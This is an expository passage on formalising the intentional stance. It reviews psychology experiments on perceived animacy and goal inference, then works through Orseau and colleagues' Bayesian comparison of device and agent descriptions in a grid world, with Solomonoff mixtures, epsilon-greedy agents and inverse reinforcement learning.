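Three further experiments in Tremoulet and Feldman's *The influence of spatial context and the role of intentionality* (2006) gave similar results. Apparent collisions with a paddle, whether still or moving, lowered ratings of how alive the moving object looked. A stationary dot in the object's path raised them, apparently because the object seemed to react to it. Tremoulet and Feldman conclude that people who see something as alive also credit it with at least a minimal mind. That may be true of dots on a screen, but it does not hold generally. Dennett's chess computer is not alive, yet its opponent attributes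 goals to it, and few people attribute goals to a tree even though it is alive. Such ratings are therefore only an indirect measure of the intentional stance.

Some of the cues that make an object seem alive are sensible guides to whether it can move itself. Szego (2009), in *An Investigation into the Motion Cues Eliciting a Perception of Animacy*, found that more people judged an object alive when it seemed to rise than when it seemed to fall, even though they judged the falling object to be faster. The difference disappeared when the displays lay flat, where gravity was irrelevant. Treating upward motion as a sign of life would help someone tell a bird from a falling stone.

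Other cues have nothing to do with whether a goal would help predict an object's movement. Szego also found that people who read only English judged an object moving from left to right to be faster and more alive than one moving at the same speed from right to left. People who also read a language written from right to left showed no such bias, so reading habits can influence what looks alive.

### Detours that infants expect

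Infants cannot rate a display, so researchers measure how long they look at it. Infants generally look longer at things that seem new or unexpected. György Gergely, Gergely Csibra and their colleagues used looking times to test whether infants as young as nine months see a moving shape as having a goal.

One group of infants repeatedly saw a rectangle jump over a barrier on its way to a circle. The experimenters then removed the barrier and showed two new events. In one, the rectangle went straight to the circle, a path the infants had never seen. In the other, it made the same jump as before. The infants looked longer at the jump, even though the straight path should have seemed newer if they were only comparing paths.

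A second group first saw the same jump with the barrier off to one side, where it blocked nothing. These infants did not look longer at one of the later events than the other. Their expectations therefore depended on whether the detour had been necessary, not just on having seen a jump. Scholl and Tremoulet report that chimpanzees gave similar results in Uller and Nichols's version of the experiment.

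Expecting a new path in new surroundings is close to Bennett's prediction that an animal would go after a rabbit "somehow". Gergely and Csibra proposed that infants take a "teleological stance", which is simpler and does not require attributing beliefs or desires. The infant relates an action, a goal and the physical surroundings, and can work out any one of them from the other two by assuming that the action is an efficient way to reach the goal. According to Liu and Spelke (2016), children attribute beliefs and desires by the age of five, on the assumption that people plan their actions to gain as much and give up as little as possible, but the origins of this ability are still an open question.

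Some sensitivity to motion cues is present even earlier. In *Newborns’ sensitivity to speed changes as a building block for animacy perception*, newborns looked longer at an object that suddenly sped up and then slowed down than at one that moved at constant speed. A single change of speed did not produce this preference. Newborns have had little chance to learn that goals help predict movement, so the preference probably does not come from such learning. But newborns could pay attention to an object without attributing a goal to it.

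### Working out a goal from a path

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, turned Gergely and Csibra's assumption of efficiency into a calculation and compared the results with human judgements. They showed people a small circle moving through a maze on a grid and asked which of three marked places it was heading for.

Their model first plans routes by calculating, for each possible goal, the total penalty for reaching it from every square. A step up, down or sideways adds a penalty of 1, as does standing still, and a diagonal step adds $\sqrt{2}$. A perfectly rational figure would always choose the route with the lowest total penalty. The model allows for mistakes by making the probability of an action proportional to $e^{\beta Q}$, where $Q$ is minus the expected total penalty for reaching the goal after choosing that action, and $\beta$ sets how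 reliably the figure chooses well. If there are only two options, with expected penalties of 5 and 6, the figure takes the better one 88% of the time when $\beta=2$ and 62% of the time when $\beta=0.5$.

The model then uses Bayes' rule to infer the goal from the actions. Baker and colleagues compared three versions. In the first, the figure has one fixed goal. In the second, it may change its goal after any step. In the third, it may have a subgoal to visit on the way, like someone who stops at a shop before going home. They also tried a simple rule that takes the goal to be whatever the figure last moved towards.

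In the first experiment, 16 people watched 99 animations, each of which paused before the figure reached its goal. A wall extended up from the bottom of the maze, with two possible goals beyond it, A in the upper right corner and B in the lower right. When the wall was solid, going round it was almost equally good for reaching either goal, and people rated A and B about equally likely. When the wall had a gap, they thought a figure that went round it was much less likely to be heading for B, because the gap would have been a shortcut. As in the infant experiments, people interpreted the same movement differently when the surroundings changed.

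In the second experiment, 16 people saw the whole path and judged what the figure's goal had been at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people watched one or more complete journeys to the same place, then judged whether the figure would take a direct route from a new starting point or one that passed through a possible subgoal. The table gives the average correlation between each model's predictions and people's ratings. Baker and colleagues calculated these correlations with a method that corrects for overfitting.

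| Model | Goal so far | Goal at an earlier point | Route from a new start |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Changing goals | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Subgoals | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest movement only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The simple rule did almost as well as the best model in the first experiment, because in most animations the latest movement already pointed to the most likely goal. It failed in a few cases, such as when a figure had gone round a wall with a gap and its latest steps fitted goals A and B equally well. People still rated A nearly twice as likely as B, but the rule gave them almost equal ratings because it didn't take the earlier part of the path into account. The fixed-goal model gave too much weight to the earlier path. When the figure then turned clearly towards B, people changed their minds at once, but the model still gave A the higher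 rating.

In the third experiment, the fixed-goal model always predicted the direct route. The changing-goals model interpreted each detour as a change of goal and so predicted further arbitrary changes. People's inferences were closer to those of the subgoal model. They took a long detour as evidence of a subgoal, and more so if journeys from different starting points passed through the same place. They did not infer a subgoal if the detour was short or if an obstacle made it necessary.

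These results are good evidence that people assume roughly efficient action when they infer goals, at least in mazes. They are much weaker evidence about when people decide that something has a goal at all, because Baker and colleagues told their participants that the figures were intelligent aliens.

### Does the chosen explanation predict better?

Most of these experiments measure what people see or expect, not whether they are right. Even in the third maze experiment, where people predicted an alien's route, there was no actual route to check their predictions against. The high correlation means that the model's predictions closely matched people's, but both could have been wrong about a real creature.

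Baker and colleagues calculated how probable each model made the paths in each experiment. For the third experiment, the negative log likelihood was 236.5 for the subgoal model and 294.3 for the changing-goals model, so subgoals described the paths much better. In all three experiments, the model that best predicted the paths also best matched people's ratings. This suggests that people choose the kind of goal that suits the evidence.

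However, the two rankings differ below first place. In the first experiment, the simple rule gave the paths the lowest probability of any model but came second in matching people's ratings. Baker and colleagues also designed the paths to include apparent detours and changes of mind. Every model they compared assumed a goal, and none was a purely physical description, so the calculation cannot show whether a goal was needed.

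Recent work gives more reason to distinguish seeing something as alive from successfully predicting what it will do. Kawabe, Akiyama and Yokosaka (2025), in *The influence of eye position on the animacy impression*, describe earlier findings that people often see a robot as alive when its movements follow a "1/f" pattern, in which slow variations are large and quick ones small. The impression is weaker when the movements are random. Medaka, a small fish, will even try to catch a dot that moves in a 1/f pattern on a screen beside the tank. Living animals move this way, so the pattern is a reasonable sign of life. But people cannot tell from it where a robot is going, and a robot could follow it without pursuing any goal. In another experiment, Kawabe (2025), in *Implied object direction from eye location enhances animacy ratings*, found that eyes suggesting which way a moving shape was facing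 made it look more alive but did not help people detect chasing.

To test whether people choose the better explanation, researchers would have to compare how well goal-based and physical models explain the same movements, and ask people to choose between the two explanations. In 2009, Baker and colleagues were working on the first part. They planned a two-level model that would decide whether a moving thing was an intentional agent, an inanimate object or a living thing without intentions, while also finding the best specific explanation of each kind. Orseau and colleagues' test has a similar structure, but they left the comparison with human judgement for later. Tremoulet and Feldman's impossible collisions would be a good place to start, because people preferred a physical explanation of them that real physics contradicts.

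## The formal physical stance: describing a system as a device

Testing whether a goal is needed to explain some behaviour requires an alternative description that mentions no goal. Orseau and colleagues built one as their formal counterpart of the physical stance. They describe a system directly by its responses to what has happened so far, and they call a system described this way a device.

### Inputs, outputs and history

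At each time step $t$, the system returns an output $y_t$ and receives an input $x_t$, each from a finite list of possibilities. A thermostat's inputs might be "cold" and "warm", and its outputs "heating on" and "heating off". The observer sees the history of inputs and outputs but cannot look inside the system.

A device is a function that takes the history of inputs and outputs and gives a probability to each possible next output. $d(y_t\mid y_{<t},x_{<t})$ is the probability that device $d$ gives to the output $y_t$ after the earlier outputs $y_{<t}$ and inputs $x_{<t}$. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of a whole run of outputs, $d(y_{<t}\mid x_{<t})$. The device does not have to predict its inputs, so unpredictable weather does not make a description of a thermostat worse.

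Outputs can depend on earlier inputs but not on later ones. McGregor, timorl and Virgo call this the causality condition in *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024). They use the same kind of function, which they call a "transducer", in their own formalisation. The idea is older than either project. Control theorists call such functions controlled stochastic processes, and information theorists call them discrete channels with memory (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025, *Formalising the intentional stance 2*).

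Orseau and colleagues assume that someone has already decided where the system ends and its surroundings begin. This boundary can be hard to draw. A glider in the Game of Life consists of different cells from one tick to the next, so an observer has to recognise the glider before identifying its inputs and outputs. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) discusses a definition of agency whose first condition is such a boundary. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, also start with the system already marked off, and list this among the assumptions that limit their results.

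Orseau and colleagues' observer sees only one history of the system. She cannot know what the system would have done in situations that never came up, and many different devices will fit what she saw. McGregor and colleagues instead assume that the theorist knows how the system would respond to any sequence of inputs, over any number of trials.

### Averaging over many devices

She therefore considers a whole set of devices and gives each one a prior weight $w_d$, with the weights adding up to 1. The device mixture $M_d$ is the weighted average of their predictions:

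$$M_d(y_{<t}\mid x_{<t})=\sum_{d} w_d\,d(y_{<t}\mid x_{<t}).$$

Suppose she considers only two devices for a heater. The "thermostat" device responds correctly with probability 0.9, where the correct response is to switch the heating on after a cold reading and off after a warm one. The "coin" device ignores the reading and switches the heating on or off with equal probability. If each device has a weight of 0.5, the mixture assigns the correct response a probability of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70 at the first step.

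The heater then responds correctly three times. The thermostat device gave this run a probability of 0.9³ = 0.729 and the coin device gave it 0.125, so the mixture gave it 0.427. Bayes' rule updates the weight of each device to its share of that total:

$$w_{d,t}=\frac{w_d\,d(y_{<t}\mid x_{<t})}{M_d(y_{<t}\mid x_{<t})}.$$

The thermostat device's weight rises to 0.3645/0.427, or about 0.85. With the new weights, the mixture gives a fourth correct response a probability of 84%. The better predictors gain weight and the mixture's predictions come to resemble theirs, so the observer never has to decide which device is the right one. The mixture is itself a device, because it takes a history and returns probabilities for the next output. McGregor and colleagues define mixtures of transducers in the same way, so each mixture is also a transducer.

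### Every computable device

The mixture can only be as good as the devices in it. For an observer with unlimited computing power, Orseau and colleagues include every device a computer program can express. They use a variant of a method Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, fixing a programming language and giving each device a weight of $2^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the length of its program in bits.

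*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* illustrates these weights with a general-purpose computer that reads its program from a series of fair coin flips. Any particular 20-bit program has a chance of $2^{-20}$, or about one in a million, of coming up. Solomonoff's prior for a sequence is the probability that the computer's output begins with it. Short programs are more likely to come up than long ones, so sequences that short programs produce have higher probability.

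The definition in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) requires the weights to add up to at most 1. There are $2^{\ell}$ strings of $\ell$ bits, so if every string were a program, each length would contribute a total weight of 1 and the sum would be infinite. The usual solution is to use a language in which no program is the beginning of a longer one.

The main attraction of this mixture is a guarantee about how well it predicts. No term in the weighted sum is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any single term. If $d^*$ is the device that correctly describes the system, then

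$$M_d(y_{<t}\mid x_{<t})\;\ge\; w_{d^*}\,d^*(y_{<t}\mid x_{<t}).$$

Taking minus the logarithm of both sides reverses the inequality and turns the product into a sum:

$$\log\frac{1}{M_d(y_{<t}\mid x_{<t})}-\log\frac{1}{d^*(y_{<t}\mid x_{<t})}\;\le\;\log\frac{1}{w_{d^*}}.$$

The left-hand side is the mixture's extra log loss, which is its negative log likelihood minus the correct device's. In the heater example, the mixture's loss after three steps is 1.23 bits and the thermostat device's is 0.46. The difference of 0.77 bits is within the limit of $\log_2(1/0.5)=1$ bit. With Solomonoff's weights, the limit in bits is the length of the correct device's program. If that program is 100 bits long, the mixture's extra loss is at most 100 bits over the whole history, even if the history lasts a million steps.

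The limit holds for every possible history, not just on average, and for every device in the mixture, whether or not it is the correct one. A single device can still do better than the mixture on a particular history. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) gives the example of a machine that prints only zeros. It has no loss on a sequence of zeros, while Solomonoff's mixture always has some because it also assigns probability to other sequences.

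If the correct device is deterministic, the guarantee also limits the total probability that the mixture assigns to wrong outputs. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) states that these probabilities, summed over all steps, never exceed $\ln(1/w)$. This follows from the limit on log loss, because $1-p \le -\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability assigned to the correct output. For a 100-bit program the sum is at most about 69, so the probability of an error must eventually become negligible.

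Nobody can run this method exactly. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) explains that a computer can approximate Solomonoff's prior from below but cannot compute it. Running more programs for longer raises the estimate towards the true value, but nobody can tell how close it is. Orseau and colleagues mention a computable alternative, the speed prior, which takes computing time into account.

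The guarantee is also weak for short histories, where the choice of programming language still matters. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows that the method succeeds in the long run even with a terrible choice, and Orseau and colleagues expect the bias from the prior to vanish quickly as the history grows. But one of their experiments lasts only 25 steps, with four possible moves per step. An observer who guessed at random would lose 2 bits per step, or 50 bits in all, so a guarantee of losing at most 100 extra bits would be useless there.

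### A table of responses in a grid world

For their experiments, Orseau and colleagues used a much smaller set of devices. A yellow triangle moves up, down, left or right on a grid with walls and four balloons, one each in red, green, blue and magenta. The experimenter chooses the triangle's moves, and the program calculates how well each kind of description fits them.

The triangle's input is the kind of cell in front of it, in the direction of its last move. The cell can be a wall, empty or one of the four balloons. The device's next move depends on this input and its last move, which together make up the context. Six kinds of cell and four last moves make 24 contexts. A deterministic device is a table that lists one move for each context, so there are $4^{24}$ possible tables, or about 280 trillion.

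One of Orseau and colleagues' tables describes a device that moves along walls. It keeps going in the same direction unless there is a wall in front of it, in which case it turns 90 degrees to its left. The device has no information about its position on the grid or about anything more than one cell ahead. It could head for a balloon on the far side of a wall only if these responses happened to lead there.

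Since real systems make mistakes, each context in the mixture has a probability for each move instead of a single fixed move. The observer doesn't know these probabilities, so she averages over all possible combinations of them with equal weight. The average has an exact formula:

$$M_d=\prod_{c}\frac{(A-1)!\;\prod_{i=1}^{A}T_{c,i}!}{(T_c+A-1)!}.$$

Here $A$ is the number of possible moves, 4. $T_{c,i}$ is the number of times the triangle made move $i$ in context $c$, and $T_c$ is the number of times it was in that context. The exclamation mark means factorial, so $4!=4\times3\times2\times1=24$. For each context, the formula multiplies $3!$ by the factorials of the four move counts and divides by $(T_c+3)!$, then multiplies the results for all contexts together. A context that never came up contributes $3!/3!=1$, so the description is not penalized for the size of the full table.

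The formula is equivalent to a simple rule for predicting one step at a time. In any context, the probability of move $i$ is

$$\frac{T_{c,i}+1}{T_c+4},$$

with the counts taken from the history so far. The first time a context comes up, each move has a probability of 1/4. If the triangle goes right, the probability that it will go right the next time is 2/5, then 3/6, then 4/7. The mixture learns by counting.

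### Two short runs

Suppose that the triangle is already moving right along an empty corridor and takes ten more steps to the right. All ten steps happen in the same context, "empty cell ahead, last move right". The probability of the run is

$$\frac{3!\times 10!}{13!}=\frac{6}{11\times12\times13}=\frac{6}{1716}\approx 0.0035.$$

The negative log likelihood is 5.66 in natural logarithms, or 8.2 bits. It would be 20 bits under random guessing and only 2 bits under a mixture of deterministic tables alone, because a quarter of all tables have "right" as the entry for this context. The other 6 bits come from allowing for mistakes. If the triangle had made nine moves to the right and then one upwards, every deterministic table would have given the run a probability of zero. The formula gives it 6/17,160, exactly a tenth of the probability of ten moves to the right.

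In the second example, the triangle goes round a small loop in an open space, moving right, down, left and up, and completes the loop three times. The cell ahead is always empty, but the last move differs from step to step, so the run uses four contexts. The triangle is in each context three times and always makes the same move there. Each context therefore contributes

$$\frac{3!\times 3!}{6!}=\frac14\times\frac25\times\frac36=0.05,$$

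and the probability of the whole run is $0.05^4$, or about $6.25\times10^{-6}$. The negative log likelihood is 11.98, or 17.3 bits, compared with 24 bits for random guessing. Twelve steps of the loop cost about twice as much as ten steps along the corridor because the mixture has to learn four responses instead of one.

A person would describe the loop with a single rule, "always turn right". The table can't express this rule, and the mixture can't apply what it learns in one context to the others. Solomonoff's mixture would do better in a long run because it includes a short program for turning right.

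In Orseau and colleagues' experiment, the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, and the device mixture's negative log likelihood was 18.01 nats, or 26.0 bits. The formula gives 26.1 bits for a four-step loop repeated over 25 steps. For 100 random moves, the mixture scored 204 bits, compared with 200 for pure guessing, so it did only slightly worse than guessing when there was no pattern to find.

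Counting works here because there are few contexts. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) points out that Orseau and colleagues tested their method only in small grid worlds. If the triangle could see the cells on all four sides instead of just the one in front, there would be up to 5,184 contexts, given six kinds of cell on each side and four last moves. In a run of 100 steps, most of the contexts that occurred might occur only once, and the mixture would learn almost nothing. The system would then look hard to describe as a device, even if its responses followed a simple rule.

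### Is a device a physical description?

Dennett's physical stance relies on an object's physical state and the laws of nature. A table of responses contains neither, so the same table could describe a clockwork toy or a triangle on a screen.

For a planet, the difference hardly matters. Suppose the outputs are the planet's positions at regular intervals, rounded so that only finitely many values are possible. The last two positions give its approximate velocity, so a short program containing Newton's law and the mass of the star can calculate the next position. This program is a device, and it is also what someone taking the physical stance would use. It works because the planet's history reveals everything about its state that matters for the prediction.

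A chess computer's history reveals much less. Someone who sees flood water inside the computer can predict that it will not make a move. The water is not one of the inputs, so a device that has predicted a thousand moves correctly will still predict the next one with high confidence. The grid-world mixture does allow for unexpected moves, and after ten moves to the right in the same context, it gives each of the other three moves a probability of 1/14. But this figure comes from counting past moves, so it would be the same whether the triangle's motor was new or about to fail.

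Biehl and Virgo stay closer to Dennett. They take the physical stance to mean using the dynamical laws of a system's microscopic constituents, and they model the system as a stochastic Moore machine. Such a machine has a set of internal states, a rule that gives the probability of each next state given the current state and input, and a function that maps each state to an output. The internal state represents the system's physical constitution.

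Different machines can produce the same behaviour. Suppose a button switches a lamp on if it is off, and off if it is on. One machine could do this with two internal states. Another could step through a ring of four states, one per press, and light the lamp in the second and fourth. An observer who saw only the button and the lamp could not tell them apart, although a fault in one of the four states would affect only the second machine. McGregor and colleagues therefore associate the physical stance with machines that have internal states. They treat a mapping from inputs to outputs as the behaviour that both mechanisms and goals are meant to explain, whereas Orseau and colleagues treat such a mapping as one of the two competing explanations.

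One defence of Orseau and colleagues is that a prediction does not need a mechanism behind it. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* treats any complete hypothesis as a probability distribution over observations, whether or not it describes an underlying process. Solomonoff's mixture does include physical descriptions, such as programs that simulate a chess computer circuit by circuit. They get very little weight because the chess program itself is far shorter than a simulation of the circuits that run it, and it predicts the same moves as long as the machine works.

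Dennett's example of the design stance is predicting a computer's moves by following its program. Orseau and colleagues left that stance out, but their definition of a device covers this kind of prediction. Dennett considers two features essential to the design stance: it predicts behaviour without regard to what the system is made of, and it assigns functions to parts. Devices in general have the first feature but need not have the second. Dennett notes that a diagram of a machine is not a design if it carries no information about what the parts do. A context table records what the triangle does at a wall but not what any part of the triangle is for, so it belongs to neither the physical stance nor the design stance.

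Orseau and colleagues also call the physical stance "mechanical", which suits devices better than "physical" does. A result favoring the device description means that describing the system's responses directly works better than describing its goals, not that anyone could predict the system from physics. Their mechanical description of AlphaGo's policy network, for example, is a list of weights, which would be the same on any computer that ran the network.

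## The formal intentional stance: describing a system as an agent

With a device description, the observer predicts the next output directly from the history. With an agent description, the observer supposes that the system is trying to optimise some function, works out which outputs would do that, and predicts those. Orseau and colleagues call an agent's inputs observations and its outputs actions, but these are the same $x$ and $y$ as before, so both kinds of description assign a probability to the same record of behaviour.

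### From a goal to the best actions

To find out which actions serve a goal, the observer needs to know what each action would lead to. The environment, $\mu$, is a function that takes the history and the latest action and assigns a probability to each possible next observation. In the grid world, the environment is the maze, and each move leads to a definite cell.

The goal is a utility function, $u$, which gives each history a score between 0 and 1. For a triangle that wants the magenta balloon, the score is 1 for reaching the balloon and 0 otherwise. A policy, $\pi$, gives the probability of each action after each history. Mathematically, a policy is the same kind of object as a device, so the two descriptions differ only in how the observer arrives at them.

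A good action may pay off only later. The discount factor, $\gamma$, is a number from 0 up to but not including 1, and each step of delay multiplies the utility by it. If $h$ is the history so far, the value of taking action $y$ is

$$V(h,y)=\mathbb{E}\big[\,u(hyx)+\gamma\,V(hyx,y')\,\big].$$

Here $x$ is the observation that follows, $y'$ is the action the policy chooses next, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the possibilities. The value of an action is its immediate utility plus the discounted value of what comes after.

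Suppose that $\gamma$ is 0.9, the triangle is three steps from the balloon along a corridor, and it gets the utility only once. A step towards the balloon has a value of 0.9² = 0.81, because the utility arrives two steps later. Bumping into the wall wastes one step and has a value of 0.9³ = 0.73. A step backwards wastes two and has a value of 0.9⁴ = 0.66. Any discount factor between 0 and 1 would give the same ranking. Without discounting, all three moves would have a value of 1, so the triangle would have no reason to prefer the step towards the balloon.

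These figures assume that the triangle makes no further detours, so the best action now depends on the best actions later. In a maze, the observer can find the best actions by working backwards from the balloon, first to the cells next to it, then to their neighbours. Orseau and colleagues did this for each balloon, using the triangle's row and column instead of its whole history.

The result is a set of best actions at each step. If the balloon is above and to the right in an open space, both "up" and "right" are in the set. A perfectly rational agent picks from the set with equal probability. Assuming a trivial goal, one that every move serves equally, therefore gives predictions no better than random guessing, because each move has a probability of 1/4.

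### Allowing for mistakes

A perfectly rational agent takes only the best actions for its goal, so a single suboptimal action would permanently rule out that goal. Orseau and colleagues therefore use an epsilon-greedy policy. With probability $1-\varepsilon$ the agent picks one of the best actions at random, and with probability $\varepsilon$ it picks one of the others at random. If there are $A$ possible actions and $B_t$ of them are best at step $t$, each best action has probability $(1-\varepsilon)/B_t$ and each other action has probability $\varepsilon/(A-B_t)$.

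In the usual definition, an agent acting at random picks from all the actions, including the best. With four actions, one of them best, and $\varepsilon=0.2$, the best action then has a probability of 85% instead of 80%. Orseau and colleagues changed the definition because theirs gives an exact formula when the observer does not know $\varepsilon$.

She handles that ignorance as she did with devices, by averaging over every possible value with equal weight. Suppose the agent takes a best action in $K$ of $T$ steps. For a fixed $\varepsilon$, the probability of its actions is

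$$\prod_{\text{best}}\frac{1}{B_t}\;\prod_{\text{other}}\frac{1}{A-B_t}\;\times\;(1-\varepsilon)^{K}\,\varepsilon^{\,T-K}.$$

The first product covers the steps at which the agent took a best action, and the second covers the rest. Neither depends on $\varepsilon$, so only the last part needs averaging:

$$\int_0^1(1-\varepsilon)^{K}\varepsilon^{\,T-K}\,d\varepsilon=\frac{1}{T+1}\binom{T}{K}^{-1}.$$

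The binomial coefficient $\binom{T}{K}$ is the number of orders in which $K$ best actions and $T-K$ mistakes can occur. The result can be derived without calculus by dropping $T+1$ points at random on a line from 0 to 1. The first point dropped lands at $\varepsilon$, and each other point stands for a step. Points above $\varepsilon$ are best actions and the rest are mistakes. The first point is equally likely to be the lowest, the second lowest and so on, so every value of $K$ from 0 to $T$ has probability $1/(T+1)$. All orders with the same $K$ are equally likely, so dividing this probability by $\binom{T}{K}$ gives the probability of one particular order.

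The probability of the whole run, given the goal, is then

$$\pi_u=\prod_{\text{best}}\frac{1}{B_t}\;\prod_{\text{other}}\frac{1}{A-B_t}\;\times\;\frac{1}{T+1}\binom{T}{K}^{-1}.$$

Like the device formula, this one amounts to learning by counting. After $n$ steps, $k$ of them best, the probability that the next action will be best is $(k+1)/(n+2)$. It starts at 1/2, and after ten best actions in a row it is 11/12. But the table of responses has a separate count for each context, while the agent formula uses a single count for the whole maze. So if the triangle has moved efficiently in one corridor, the observer expects it to do so in the next, even if she has never seen it there.

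The average over all values of $\varepsilon$ includes agents that avoid their own goals. When one action in four is best, an agent with $\varepsilon=3/4$ moves at random, and one with a higher $\varepsilon$ picks the best action less often than chance. When two of the four are best, an agent moves at random if $\varepsilon=1/2$. The number of best actions varies across Orseau and colleagues' maze, which probably explains why they found that an $\varepsilon$ of around 0.6 best fitted a run of random moves.

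### Averaging over goals

The observer doesn't know the goal either, so she gives each utility function a weight $w_u$ and adds up the results:

$$M_g=\sum_u w_u\,\pi_u.$$

Orseau and colleagues' experiments used four goals, one for each balloon, each with a weight of 1/4. The observer has already described two short runs with the device mixture, and can now use this mixture of goals to describe them as an agent's behavior.

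In the first run, the triangle takes ten steps to the right along a corridor. Suppose it starts where two corridors cross, with a balloon at the end of each of the four arms, and that the balloon on the right is still further on when the run ends. At each step, "right" is the only best action for an agent that wants that balloon, so $K=10$, every $B_t$ is 1, and the probability of the run is 1/11. For an agent that wants any other balloon, all ten steps are mistakes, and each mistake is one of three possible wrong moves. The mixture gives

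$$\frac14\left(\frac1{11}+3\times\frac{3^{-10}}{11}\right)\approx\frac1{44}\approx 0.023.$$

The negative log likelihood is 5.5 bits. Two of these bits specify which balloon the triangle wants, and the other 3.5 come from not knowing how reliable the triangle is. The three wrong balloons contribute almost nothing to the likelihood. Bayes' rule also gives the probability of each goal after each step. The balloon on the right has a posterior probability of 50% after one step, 75% after two and 90% after three.

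In the second run, the triangle moves right, down, left and up, and completes this loop three times. Suppose the four balloons are far away on the diagonals of the open space. Two actions are then always best for any balloon. For the balloon at the upper right, they are "up" and "right", so half the triangle's twelve moves are best and half are mistakes. The same holds for the other three balloons. Each goal therefore gives the run the same probability, and so does the mixture:

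$$\frac{1}{2^{12}}\times\frac{1}{13}\times\frac{1}{924}\approx 2.0\times10^{-8}.$$

That is 25.6 bits, compared with 24 for random guessing. An agent with $\varepsilon=1/2$ would match random guessing exactly, and the extra 1.6 bits again come from not knowing $\varepsilon$. After three loops, each balloon still has a posterior probability of 1/4. However long the triangle circles, the observer learns nothing about which balloon it wants.

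### Agents that change their minds

Each term of the mixture assumes that the agent has one goal throughout, so a triangle that heads for one balloon and then turns towards another looks like a poor agent under either goal. Baker and colleagues' maze experiments had shown that people readily interpret such a path as a change of goal, and Orseau and colleagues wanted their observer to be able to do the same.

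They borrowed a method from data compression. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2011), in *Context Tree Switching*, average over sequences of models instead of single models, so that a different model can make the prediction at each step. Here the models are agents with different goals. After step $t$, the agent keeps its goal with probability $t/(t+1)$. With probability $1/(t+1)$ it draws one afresh from the original list. (The draw may return the old goal, which is a small simplification of Veness and colleagues' rule.)

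An agent that never draws again has to pass up the chance at every step. The probability of this is

$$\frac12\times\frac23\times\frac34\times\dots\times\frac{t}{t+1}=\frac1{t+1},$$

because each numerator cancels the denominator before it. If the agent in fact has a single goal, allowing for changes therefore adds at most $\log_2(t+1)$ bits to the loss, or 6.7 bits after 100 steps. A constant 10% chance of changing would add about 15 bits over the same period, and the cost would keep growing in proportion to the length of the run.

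Describing an actual change of goal takes $\log_2(t+1)$ bits for the change and, with four balloons, 2 bits for the new goal, which makes 7 bits at step 31. An agent with $\varepsilon=0.1$ and one best action at each step takes that action with probability 0.9 and any particular wrong one with probability 0.033. Each step where the agent takes the best action for the new goal and not the old one therefore saves 4.8 bits, so two such steps save more than the 7 bits added.

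Four goals and 100 steps give 4<sup>100</sup>, or about 10<sup>60</sup>, possible sequences of goals. But the observer needs to keep only one weight per goal and update it at each step, as Veness and colleagues showed for models in general. Orseau and colleagues found that this method did not combine well with the exact average over $\varepsilon$, so they replaced that average with 50 evenly spaced values from 0 to 1. This makes the calculation about 50 times longer and may work less well for runs of more than a few hundred steps.

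They tested the switching prior on a run in which the triangle turns back before reaching one balloon and then goes to the green one. The negative log likelihood was 43.7 bits with the switching prior and 132.9 bits without it. The posterior probabilities of the goals also changed sensibly along the path. Once the triangle entered the first corridor, its target was clearly not the magenta balloon, but it could still have been any of the other three. After the triangle turned back, its new target remained uncertain until it passed the entrance to the middle corridor.

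### A form of Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function and an algorithm finds a policy that earns a lot of reward. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the reward function from the behaviour. The computer scientist Stuart Russell set out the problem in 1998. Two years later, he and Andrew Ng gave algorithms for it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* and proposed, among other uses, finding out what a natural system is optimising.

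Usually more than one reward function can explain an agent's behaviour. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe an agent whose preferred action in one state leads at random to any of three states, including the one it is already in, so it may want to be in any of the three. They therefore give every reward function a prior probability and use Bayes' rule to calculate a posterior. Orseau and colleagues do the same with utility functions, though the posterior is not their goal.

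Bayes' rule divides by the probability of the observed behaviour, averaged over all the reward functions. Ramachandran and Amir point out that this number is hard to calculate, and they avoid it because comparing two reward functions requires only the ratio of their probabilities. Orseau and colleagues need the number to compare agents with devices. It is $M_g$, the probability of the behaviour if the system is an agent of some kind. With four balloons it is a sum of four terms, but a realistic set of goals would make it much harder to calculate.

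The observer does not have to predict the agent's observations, just as she did not have to predict a device's inputs. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains why for the standard case: the environment's responses have the same probabilities under every reward function, so these probabilities cancel when the observer compares reward functions using Bayes' rule.

Ramachandran and Amir model mistakes differently, and explicitly exclude epsilon-greedy agents. Like Baker and colleagues, they make the probability of an action of value $Q$ proportional to $e^{\alpha Q}$, where $\alpha$ expresses confidence in the agent. In the corridor example with $\gamma=0.9$, bumping into the wall had a value of 0.73 and stepping backwards 0.66. With $\alpha=10$, their agent bumps into the wall about twice as often as it steps backwards, whereas an epsilon-greedy agent makes these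 two mistakes equally often.

The exponential rule seems more realistic, since a weak chess player overlooks a distant threat far more often than he gives away his queen. But neither rule describes mistakes that follow a pattern, such as always overlooking attacks along a diagonal. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) raises the concern that inaccurate models of behaviour may cause systematic errors in inferences about goals. In a test of whether a system is an agent or a device, such models would also make real agents look less like agents, because the observer would treat predictable mistakes as random.

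*IRL in General Environments* notes that most work on inverse reinforcement learning assumes an environment with finitely many states, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. Orseau and colleagues' definitions allow the environment, the utility and the policy to depend on the entire history. Their experiments do not need this generality, since the triangle's position alone determines where it can go.

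### Inverting AIXI

The experimenters wrote the list of four balloons. For an observer with unlimited computing power, Orseau and colleagues suggest including every computable utility function, with Solomonoff's weights, which favor goals with short programs. They say this would amount to "inverting" AIXI, an ideal agent that Marcus Hutter defined in 2000.

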